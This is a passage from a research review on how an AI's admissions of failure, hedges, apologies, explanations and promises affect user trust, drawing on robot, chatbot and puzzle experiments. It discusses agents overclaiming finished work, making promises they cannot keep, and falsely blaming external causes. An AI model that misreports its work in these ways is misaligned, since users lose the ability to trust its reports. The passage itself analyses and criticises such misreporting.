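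People with the skill to judge an output themselves may get more from such marks. Weisz and colleagues interviewed 11 software engineers about a tool that translated code between programming languages and highlighted in red the parts it was least confident about. The engineers found the highlighting helpful for understanding the translation, and several discovered real errors in it. But the interviews had no comparison group, so some of them might have found the errors without the red marks.

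### Lowering trust on purpose

Trust dampening is the counterpart of trust repair for users who trust a system too much. It deliberately lowers their expectations, for example by warning them that the system may do badly on the next task. A dampening message about the whole system has the same weakness as a disclaimer, and it can harm users who already trust the system too little.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid this by changing what the assistant said according to each user's latest trust rating. If the rating was above 8 out of 10, the assistant gave its answer and reasons it might be wrong. If the rating was below 5, it gave its answer and reasons in favor of it. For ratings in between, it gave only the answer and its confidence.

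In one test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, 30 people used the adaptive version and 30 used a version that never gave reasons. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42.4% with the adaptive version and 56.4% without it. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44.4% with the adaptive version and 65.1% without it. Accuracy on these high-trust and low-trust decisions was also higher with the adaptive version, at 67.8% compared with 58.4%, so participants were not just exchanging one kind of error for the other.

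The reasons against an answer contained some information about whether the answer was right. The assistant attempted each question ten times and chose the most common answer. It took the argument against that answer from an attempt that had reached a different one, so users saw objections only when the ten attempts disagreed.

Giving reasons against every answer worked less well. In an earlier experiment with a simulated, overconfident AI, participants with high trust did worse when they always saw counterarguments than when they never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop reading the counterarguments closely, which is also a common complaint about disclaimers. Making people wait 10 seconds before accepting an answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

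Adapting to a user's trust is harder outside a laboratory. The assistant needed a trust rating after every problem, and the researchers' best method for predicting those ratings from earlier events had a correlation of only 0.51 with the real ones. It also wouldn't make sense to adjust admissions of failure to the user's trust. An assistant can reasonably give a distrustful user fewer arguments against its answers, but it should still tell her about files it skipped.

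### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an admission must separate failures from successes. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from a set of 24 similar ones. The person sees the finished pattern but not the pieces. In the recordings, the AI often just repeated the person's vague description, and it chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

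The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who took the person's role and decided whether to accept or question each placement. One group read the AI's original messages, and another read the same messages with a precise description of the piece it had placed. Two more groups read the descriptions with added hedges. For one, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged wherever the AI had reported high uncertainty. A final group read the original messages and could also see the board.

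The last two columns, calculated from the acceptance rates, give the share of placements on which people would decide well, by accepting a right placement or questioning a wrong one. The final column assumes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that the acceptance rates for right and wrong placements each stay the same.

| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Good decisions, AI right 36% of the time | Good decisions, AI right 80% of the time |
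|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% | 68% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| Description, hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 67% | 72% |
| Description, hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% | 66% |

People who read only the original messages couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Descriptions of the piece helped even when the AI admitted no doubt, because people could compare them with the piece they had asked for. Hedges on wrong placements helped further, and people who read them did about as well as those who could see the board.

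Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did not help. They made people less willing to accept placements in general, including right ones, and people were no better at telling the two apart than with the description alone. With a more reliable AI, such hedges could leave people worse off than the original, uninformative messages. (The calculation is a little harsh, because questioning a right placement may cost only a moment.)

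The hedges failed because placements that carried one were barely more likely to be wrong than placements overall (about 69% compared with 64%). People had no way of knowing which hedges to ignore, and they accepted hedged placements less often whether the placements were right or wrong. When the AI's uncertainty triggered a hedge on a right placement, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% among people who saw the same placement without the hedge. On wrong placements, acceptance was 41% with the hedge and 57% without it.

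Random hedges improved accuracy in the medical experiment, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may be that people in the medical experiment could follow a link or search the web to find out whether the answer was right. The puzzle participants could say that they would ask the AI to explain or verify its choice, but they never received a reply. If this is the reason, an admission can improve reliance either by being more common after failures than after successes or by prompting a check that distinguishes the two. A vague admission about files that the user has no time to read would do neither.

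### Failures that the system can identify

Hedging in the right places is hard for a model judging its own guesses. Poelitz and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, on the puzzle. A rule that added a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but it would also have hedged 41% to 48% of the correct ones. Pieces that looked alike raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly raised the models' uncertainty, because a model tended to choose the wrong look-alike almost as confidently as it would have chosen the correct piece.

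A coding agent that skipped 15 files can name them from its log instead of guessing, and it can likewise report a tool error or a test that didn't run. Results from hedging may therefore understate how much admitting failures can improve calibration, at least when the failures leave a record. An agent that read past a security flaw without noticing it has only its own uncertainty to go on, so its warnings may be as badly placed as the hedges in the puzzle.

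Even an accurate admission could make the user trust the rest of the work less. In the puzzle experiment, the group that saw hedges only on wrong placements also became somewhat warier of unhedged ones, accepting fewer of the wrong ones (37% against 51%) and slightly fewer of the right ones (74% against 79%) than people who read only the descriptions. The added caution therefore applied mostly to wrong placements, probably because the descriptions gave people something to judge by. The group that saw hedges also accepted 34% of the hedged placements, all of which were wrong. People can still hope that a hedged answer is right, which is not possible with a specific admission such as "I did not open these 15 files".

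## What an admission has to contain to help

An agent that says "I did not open these 15 files" about the billing folder could also explain why, apologize, promise to do better or say that it has since read the files. Each of these statements gives the user different information.

| Part | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | "Something may have gone wrong with my review." | That she should check, but not where |
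| Naming | "I did not open the 15 files in the billing folder." | Which files still need reading |
| Cause | "My file search skips restricted folders." | Where else the same thing may have happened |
| Apology | "I'm sorry." | Nothing about the files |
| Promise | "From now on I will list every unopened file." | What to expect next time, if it is true |
| Fix | "I have now read them and found one more problem." | That the review is complete, if it is true |

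An agent can overclaim while making an admission, because a reported fix is a new claim of success and a promise often implies one.

### A robot that fails at a puzzle

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns with it to place flat pieces on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it had picked the piece up. Most participants saw each failure once, and the rest saw the same failure three times.

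Each participant saw the robot react to failure in three ways. After one failure, it said nothing. After another, it said something might have gone wrong, apologized and asked the participant to make any fixes needed. After a third, it named the failure and apologized, and it also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up.

Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. The table shows how trust varied with the failure and the robot's reaction. The table's figures come from the researchers' statistical model, which sets trust after a silent freeze to zero. The model uses its own units, so only the differences between figures matter.

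| Failure | Said nothing | Said something might be wrong | Named the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froze | 0 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Misplaced a piece | −4.01 | −2.13 | −1.52 (and fixed it) |
| Failed to pick up a piece | −4.99 | −2.29 | −1.26 (and fixed it) |

When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, the vague message raised trust about three quarters as much as naming and fixing the failure did. The difference could be due to chance. The robot always fixed these two failures when it named them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming a failure from the effect of fixing it. The robot named a failure without fixing anything only after it froze, when there was nothing to fix.

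Participants could see the misplaced piece for themselves, but their comments suggest why even a vague message helped so much. One said of the misplaced piece, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." Another didn't know whether to step in when the robot stayed silent. From the vague message, participants learned that the robot was at fault and that they could correct the mistake. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse.

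A vague message would be much less useful if an AI system had left a folder unread. Someone looking at a puzzle can see which piece to move, but a user who reads "something may have gone wrong with my review" would have to recheck all 40 files. The experiment shows that people like a robot to acknowledge a failure, but it tested only failures they could see.

Having the robot acknowledge the freeze didn't help. The researchers conclude that it lowered trust, but the differences between acknowledging the freeze and staying silent were small enough to be due to chance. Some participants had thought the robot was processing during the pause, so the acknowledgment may have alerted them to a failure they hadn't recognized.

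Other robot studies suggest that fixing a failure helps restore trust. The puzzle researchers cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. In an online study by Lee and colleagues, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing. But people can see a robot move a puzzle piece, whereas a user whose coding agent reports that it has now read the billing folder again has only the agent's report to rely on.

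### Explanations and excuses

For language models, *Who's Sorry Now* compared three kinds of apology. It showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching to Alice when she had said she liked solving problems, or cited an article that didn't exist. Participants then chose between two of these apologies:

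- a rote apology, which was just "I'm sorry"
- an explanatory apology, such as one saying that the chatbot hadn't allowed for a time difference
- an empathic apology, which acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused

Across 1,326 choices, participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and rote ones least, but the results depended on the error. They clearly preferred the explanation for the wrong reservation time. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanation had no reliable advantage over "I'm sorry". For the invented article, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

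About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Among those who rejected one, 19% said it contained unnecessary information and 12% said it made excuses or shifted blame. In the career advice case, the chatbot attributed its answer to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was avoiding responsibility. Most people who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

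The explanations also differed in how much they could help Alice. When the chatbot said it had ignored a time difference, she could tell that she should check her other bookings. The chatbot explained the invented article by saying that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without verifying them. It then recommended another article, and Alice accepted it at once. If the explanation was true, she should have checked the new article too. Some participants who rejected explanatory apologies said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, which would be a sensible reaction here.

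The study measured which apology people preferred, so it can't show how much any of them affected trust. Every apology came with the same correct answer, and Alice was always satisfied with it. People who see two apologies side by side may care about differences they would hardly notice in a single reply. However, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reviews robot studies that give some support for explanations. In one study, detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgments. In another, explanations worked better with an apology than without one.

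### Leaving the user with work to do

In an experiment reported in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people dealt with an online shop's conversational customer service agent that either misunderstood them or failed to understand them. Trust was higher when the agent then apologized, explained its response or offered alternatives than when it attempted no repair, but asking a question made no significant difference.

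Questions may have done poorly because they admit an error but leave the user to find it. The illustration in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, which is about a later experiment by the same researchers, gives the example "Could you please point out where I made an error?" Konopka and Wiesche likewise found that repairs the agent made by itself worked better than those that needed the user's help. The puzzle robot's request for help did raise trust, but participants could see what needed moving, and moving it took only a moment.

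A system that misunderstands a request carries on as if it had understood, much like a system that overclaims, whereas one that reports that it doesn't understand is admitting a failure. The abstract of Konopka and Wiesche's paper doesn't compare trust after these two errors.

The closest evidence is *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, by Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023). They showed 150 people a chatbot that failed because the customer had given too much information, given too little, or asked something it couldn't solve. The type of error made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or attitudes to the company. But failing to answer is different from confidently answering the wrong question. Zhang (2021) compared three kinds of technical failure in robots and found that the type of failure affected trust in some cases. So it is unclear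 whether people judge a misunderstanding more harshly than other failures.

In the experiment by Braggaar and colleagues, trust depended more on what the chatbot did next. Trust was highest when the chatbot passed the customer to a human employee, lower when it offered options and lowest when it asked the customer to repeat the question. The researchers also studied 100 real conversations with a public transport company's chatbot, 69 of which broke down. In 31 of its 117 attempts at repair, the chatbot asked customers to repeat or rephrase, although this was the least effective response in the experiment.

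The response that satisfies users most may not be the one that builds the most trust. *Who's Sorry Now* cites a study in which acknowledging and explaining a failure did more than compensation alone to build trust and make people willing to return, although compensation may have left them more satisfied at first. A developer who refunds users after a failed task might therefore get good ratings that day without giving them a reason to believe the system's next report. In the Utrecht experiment on robot teammates, however, compensation repaired trust best.

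### Taking the blame

An explanation also assigns blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), 37 people judged AI agents that sincerely accepted blame for their mistakes to be more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The studies that Harland and colleagues reviewed had mixed results, but they mostly favored accepting blame.

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a journal article, describes a contrary result. In two experiments, participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error and either offered no apology, apologized without giving a cause, blamed its own limitations or blamed something external. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved their answers toward the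 advice.

After an error and an apology, reliance on the AI fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 34 for the human expert. The difference in reported confidence was not significant. An apology from the AI that gave no cause didn't significantly restore reliance or confidence. Giving a cause restored some reliance when people were estimating weights, and an external cause worked better than an internal one. Giving a cause made no reliable difference when people were rating attractiveness. OwnYourAI gives no sample sizes, so it's hard to say how precise these results are.

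Blaming an external cause may have worked because it implied that the AI might do well on a different kind of image. The AI said that the information it had received didn't include similar images. When it blamed itself, it said that the tool didn't yet support certain features, and participants had no reason to expect the next image to lack those features.

How human the system seems could also explain the disagreement. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played an investment game with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like agent. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, the human-like agent restored trust better when it blamed itself, and the machine-like agent when it blamed something else. A coding agent could count as either, since it writes fluently in the first person but is obviously a program.

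None of this justifies choosing the cause that sounds best. OwnYourAI adds that falsely blaming an external factor might sometimes be permissible, such as to keep the user of a navigation aid calm, but that would be a second false report. If a coding agent blamed the user's folder permissions for a fault in its own search, she would change the permissions and keep relying on the faulty search. Even an honest apology can cause overreliance if it increases the user's trust without helping her see which outputs are wrong.

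### When a promise becomes a second overclaim

A promise to improve can help until the system breaks it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation of its failure. In an online experiment reported in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot repeatedly failed by giving spoken information that didn't match its nonverbal signals. Participants' trust fell significantly more when the robot had broken a promise to improve than when it had only given a general apology.

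Broken promises aren't always worse than apologies. In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, which involved a different kind of failure, promises did about as well as apologies even though the robot made three mistakes.

An agent's promise can also be misleading from the start. "It won't happen again" suggests that something has changed, but a language model doesn't learn from a conversation unless its developer retrains it or the agent saves a note for later sessions. If neither happens, the agent is as likely to skip a folder next week as it was before.

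Users may not discover for some time that an agent hasn't fixed a problem it promised to fix. Suppose an agent that skips a folder in 10% of jobs promises to stop, but nothing about it has changed. It still has a 90% chance of keeping the promise on the next job, and only after seven jobs is it more likely than not to have broken it. An experiment that ends soon after the promise would record the gain in trust and miss the later loss.

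An actual fix can also raise expectations. In the puzzle experiment, participants thought the robot was less intelligent after a failure if it had named and fixed its previous failure than if it had ignored that failure. This comparison adjusts for their previous ratings, which the fix had tended to raise, so the adjustment may explain some of the difference. But it would make sense for people to be disappointed when a robot fails again after just showing it could handle its mistakes.

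A narrower promise, such as "I will list each folder as I finish it," is easier to keep, and the user can check it during the same job. The list also gives her the information that was missing the first time.

### Explaining at the time or later

In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that could help them put out larger fires. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when they needed it. Half of the participants read "I'm busy," while the others read that it first had to help someone leave the building. The robot was available again 30 seconds later. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

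| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end, trust had almost fully recovered among those who received it. A researcher who measured trust only right after the refusal would have concluded that explaining made little difference. Satisfaction ratings that a company collects as soon as its agent admits a failure could miss the benefit of an explanation in the same way.

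The evidence for recovery is weaker than the table suggests. Participants completed a 20-question trust survey before and after the game, and their scores fell by almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). The explanation was also an unusually good excuse, since few people would object to a robot rescuing someone. Both groups received their message during the refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining then is better than explaining later.

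Earlier experiments on emergency evacuation did examine timing. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) simulated an office evacuation to test apologies, promises and additional reasons to trust a robot that had made a mistake. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that the apologies and promises in this earlier work could repair trust, but their effectiveness depended strongly on when the robot delivered them.

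*When Robots Say No* describes the result as fewer people following the robot when it tried to repair trust after the violation rather than during it. "During" could mean while the robot was making its mistake or while people were deciding whether to follow it out of the building. A coding agent can easily account for both readings by reporting the skipped folder immediately and listing the unread files again when the user asks whether the code is ready for release, since that is when the user is deciding whether to rely on it.

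### Severity, task and culture

With both robots and chatbots, acknowledging a failure that the user can see usually works better than ignoring it, although the pooled effect of trust repair in robot experiments is small. The exceptions seem to be failures the user considers trivial. In the puzzle experiment, participants ranked the freeze as less severe than the other failures, and it was the only one for which an acknowledgment didn't help. But it was also the only one that needed no fix, so severity may not be the reason.

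In MSI's *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?* (2022), Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel argue that apologizing before a customer has complained can be worse than saying nothing, because the company is declaring that its service was inadequate. This makes sense for a slightly late delivery, which the customer may not mind. But an unread billing folder could let a security flaw into a release, even if it causes the user no trouble at first. Developers therefore can't rely on what users notice or complain about to decide which failures an agent should admit.

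The importance of a task may affect trust less than expected. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service*, found that a chatbot's failures reduced trust, but the ratings people gave afterward didn't depend on how critical the task was. But participants in such experiments don't suffer the consequences of a failed task, so real users might react more strongly.

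People also want different things from an admission. In *Who's Sorry Now*, people who wanted to understand and control chatbots tended to prefer explanations, while those who enjoyed chatting with them preferred empathy. An experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021) found that the effects of apologies, denials, explanations and promises often depended on how human-like the robot looked.

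None of these experiments reports a comparison between countries, so they show little about the effect of culture. The puzzle experiment recruited mostly students and staff at an Australian university, and the transport chatbot's customers were Dutch. Fuoli and colleagues suspected that Swedes' high trust in one another had made their student participants lenient toward a company that denied bribery. If so, the same admission could have a different effect where people expect companies to lie.

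## What single sessions and repeated use each show

Even if admitting a failure lowers a user's trust at first, it may help later. After a few months she may know what the agent tends to get wrong, believe its success reports and still be using it. Most of the experiments described so far took place in a single session, so they could measure any initial loss of trust but not any later benefit.

### Four designs

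Researchers can study reactions to failure with one error and one rating, with several errors in a single session, with several sessions over days or weeks, or with records of ordinary use. The table shows which effects each design can detect.

| Effect | One error, one rating | Several errors in a session | Several sessions over days or weeks | Records of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
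| Recovery | No | Over minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty wearing off | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Habit | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dropout | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes, but seldom the reason |
| Discovery after a delay | No | Over minutes | Yes, if researchers arrange it | Only if users mention it |
| What caused a change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

(The last row assumes that researchers assign people to different versions at random in the first three designs.)

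Novelty can wear off quickly. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports how people reacted to a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory. Among those who used it more than once, about 71% stopped recording it and 43% disengaged, for example by walking away or looking at their phones while it worked. They still remembered its mistakes, and about 43% reacted when it completed a step it had previously failed. One said, "oh it worked this time." (These percentages match five and three people out of seven, so the group may have been very small.) Looking at a phone could mean that someone trusted the robot to finish or had lost interest. Records of ordinary use are often ambiguous in the same way, since a user who stops opening an agent's log may be confident, busy or bored.

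Habit could make an admission of failure less useful. After 50 accurate reports, a user may skim the next one and miss the line that lists the files the AI system did not read.

Dropout can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 100 users rate their trust in an agent at 5 out of 7, and it then admits several failures. Thirty of them fall to 2 and stop using it, while the other 70 rise to 5.5 because they appreciate the candor. Average trust across all 100 has fallen to 4.45, but a survey of the remaining users a month later would show an average of 5.5.

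### One error and one rating

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. Although everyone ended up with a valid schedule, participants had less trust in an adviser who had made the mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. The AI gained no trust by catching it. Even a corrected error can therefore lower trust immediately, but a single rating can't show how long that loss of trust lasts.

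A single rating also makes the effect of an error's timing hard to interpret. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people acted as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw a classifier's verdicts on 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Another 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

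Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military version, a severe final error left trust 0.85 points lower than no error at all. The difference in the social media version was 0.55 points, which could be due to chance, since each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late errors damage trust most. But people who saw the error last rated the classifier immediately afterward, while people who saw it first rated it after 13 more verdicts, all correct. One person who saw the error first said, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Late errors may do more lasting harm, or people may have had no chance to regain trust before the rating. Asking those who saw the error last to rate the classifier again after 13 correct verdicts would help separate these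 explanations.

Ratings that users give as soon as an agent admits a failure may exaggerate the lasting cost of the admission in the same way.

### A construction robot that fails twice

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* measured trust repeatedly within a session. Thirty students at an American university worked with a four-legged robot for 90 to 120 minutes. In one task, the robot fetched foam blocks for a small wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. This second task is closer to an agent's report because the student depended on the robot's count.

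In each task, the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for another chance. Students rated their overall trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

| Time of rating | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
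| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure and rose by 8.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44%. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of a 20.1-point drop. After the first apology, average trust was back to its level before students had worked with the robot.

The researchers also asked students after each task whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar one. After one failure 90% said yes, but after two only 63% did, which is a drop from 27 people to 19. Yet the trust ratings at the end of the two tasks differed by only about 4 points. A company that looked only at those ratings would have missed that more than a third of its users were ready to give up on the robot. (The researchers also write that they randomized the order of the tasks, which would blur the comparison between the ratings.)

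Students who refused another chance commonly mentioned "two errors in two simple tasks". Some who agreed said the robot had earned one more try by apologizing and clearly acknowledging its mistake. The apology may have kept some people willing to continue, but every student received one, so nobody knows how many would have continued without it. Trust might also have risen a little by itself as the shock of the failure passed.

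The series also cannot show lasting repair. Students gave their final rating after a short pause, and the session then ended, so they never saw whether the robot did better next time. Nobody asked them again the next day. Among the 12 students aged 18 to 24, trust rose after each apology but began to fade even over the short pause. The eight students aged 25 to 30 kept their gains. These groups are too small to establish an effect of age, but the fading is a reason to doubt any rating taken seconds after an apology. The researchers call for studies lasting days to weeks to measure how long the repair lasts.

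### Early and late breaches

A study comparing early and late failures should give people equal time to recover from each. Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) did this in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, which reports two experiments with 138 and 108 students. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other's cooperation.

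Students played with a computer program that they thought was another person. The program betrayed some students twice in a row, in rounds 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12, and never betrayed the others. It then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student chose. After 20 of these rounds, students learned that ten remained. The table shows how often they cooperated in those last ten.

| When the partner betrayed them | First experiment | Second experiment |
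|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Students cooperated least if the partner had betrayed them at the start, even though they had since seen as many good rounds as the other groups. The second experiment also tracked their feelings. Immediate betrayal caused the most anger, but after 20 good rounds the groups were about equally angry. Students' opinion of the partner straight after the betrayal explained how they played at the end, while their anger didn't. This suggests that a bad start does lasting harm by leaving a poor first impression.

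These results appear to contradict those of Freel and colleagues, who found that severe errors damaged trust most when they came last. One explanation is that late failures do more damage at first, while the damage from early ones lasts longer. Another is that people react differently to a classifier's mistake than to a partner's choice to exploit them. Findings on timing also conflict in robot studies. Freel and colleagues cite one in which late failures did more damage and another in which severe early failures did.

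Lount and colleagues suggest that the apology in the money game did so little because the betrayal came at the start. An apology might work better for an agent that has already worked well for a few weeks.

Recovery can also be less complete than it looks. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, students knew that neither they nor their partner could lose future cooperation by betraying the other. In the first experiment, 62% of students who had never been betrayed still cooperated in that round, compared with 49% of those whose partner had betrayed them late. The difference between betrayed and never-betrayed students was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled both experiments and all three timings, and then only on a one-sided test. If the difference is real, some students had kept cooperating in earlier rounds because it benefited them, without fully trusting the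 partner again. A user who has caught a false report might likewise keep giving an agent routine work but review the code herself before a release. The number of tasks she hands over would then overstate how far her trust had recovered.

An earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), used a betting game in which people saw an AI's answers and its stated confidence. A few wrong answers given with high confidence were enough to damage trust, and here too it recovered very slowly. A confident wrong answer that someone else exposes resembles a discovered overclaim, although this AI only gave advice.

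### When trust rises although errors continue

People's trust in a system can grow over several sessions even if the system doesn't improve. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a 2025 study by Alzahrani, Nasir and co-workers, trust in a small humanoid robot rose across sessions although its error rate stayed the same. The increase appeared in participants' ratings and in behavior such as smiling.

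Repeated sessions can all take place on one day. In a related experiment, *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad had 45 people play a card game of bluff with advice from the same type of robot. The four sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes each, with five-minute breaks between them. That is long enough for people to get used to a robot, but too short to observe them forming a habit or discovering a month later that it had misled them.

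The researchers' model of trust suggests why it might rise while errors continue. They put trust and experience on a scale from 0 to 1 and update trust after each session:

new trust = old trust + 0.25 × (latest experience − old trust)

In the full model, experience depends on the robot's performance, the person's decisions, risk and uncertainty. To simplify, suppose it is just the share of tasks that go well, which stays at 0.8. Over four sessions, trust that starts at 0.5 will rise to 0.58, 0.63, 0.67 and then 0.71, while trust that starts at 0.95 will fall to 0.85. Trust can therefore rise at a constant error rate because people expected worse, even if they have forgiven nothing. The gains also shrink over time. Ahmad, Alzahrani and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Modelling Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*. Trust was higher in the last of four sessions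 than in the first, but did not change significantly from the second to the fourth.

This kind of model has no obvious way to handle a delayed discovery. Suppose a user learns in week four that a report from week one was false. An experience she had counted as good was actually bad, and she may also begin to doubt the reports from weeks two and three. The formula would treat the discovery only as one more bad experience.

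Studies lasting weeks or years are rarer. In *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues observed people over three weeks in a real house with a companion robot that performed its tasks either correctly or with errors. Alzahrani and colleagues report that errors at either the beginning or the end were associated with a loss of trust, and they list the study among those with small samples.

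*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest period of use. It studied logistics experts, some of whom had worked with an AI planning system since it was introduced several years earlier. The review *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that the experts' trust grew, although the system remained imperfect, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. The review also describes professional dancers who gradually came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned its patterns.

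If people learn to trust an imperfect system by learning how it fails, admitting failures could have benefits that a single session wouldn't show. A user who reads every week that the agent skipped restricted folders will learn to check those folders, and she can then accept the rest of its work with more confidence. She can't learn this from an agent that claims to have read everything. However, the planners could see the system's suggestions before acting on them, which made learning easier for them than it would be for someone relying on a report of work already done.

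Interviews with experienced users have limits too. People have to remember how they felt years ago, and anyone who gave up on the system and left may not be there to interview. The planners' trust grew along with their skill, so the study can't separate their trust in the system from their confidence in using it.

### What ratings and surveys miss

A person's rating of an AI may not change even when researchers ask for it repeatedly. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

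In 67.3% of trials, the report didn't change. On average, reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule would require (0.49 of the way), but the ones that did move went nearly the whole distance (0.95). The usual conclusion from such an average, that everyone learns slowly from an AI's errors, may therefore be wrong. A small average fall in trust after an admission could likewise come from a few users who lose a lot of trust and many who report no change. Those few may be the ones who later stop using the agent.

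An unchanged answer doesn't prove that someone has learned nothing, since she may have rounded it. Biswas and colleagues' benchmark shows how small a sensible change can be. If someone starts with belief p₀, gives it as much weight as S past tasks, and then sees c successes and f failures, her new belief should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

With p₀ at 80% and S at 10, one success should raise her belief to only 81.8%, while one failure should lower it to 72.7%. If she has also seen 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure should lower it from 80% to just 79.3%. After months of use, a failure might not show up in a trust rating even if she takes it fully into account.

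Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, though. People who never changed their answer in 30 trials ended up an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the others, so they can't all have kept their answer because it was right to begin with.

Surveys over longer periods are hard to interpret for other reasons. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The proportion who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. But the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined, so part of the rise could come from changes in who answered. The study also had no comparison group, and AI use was growing generally.

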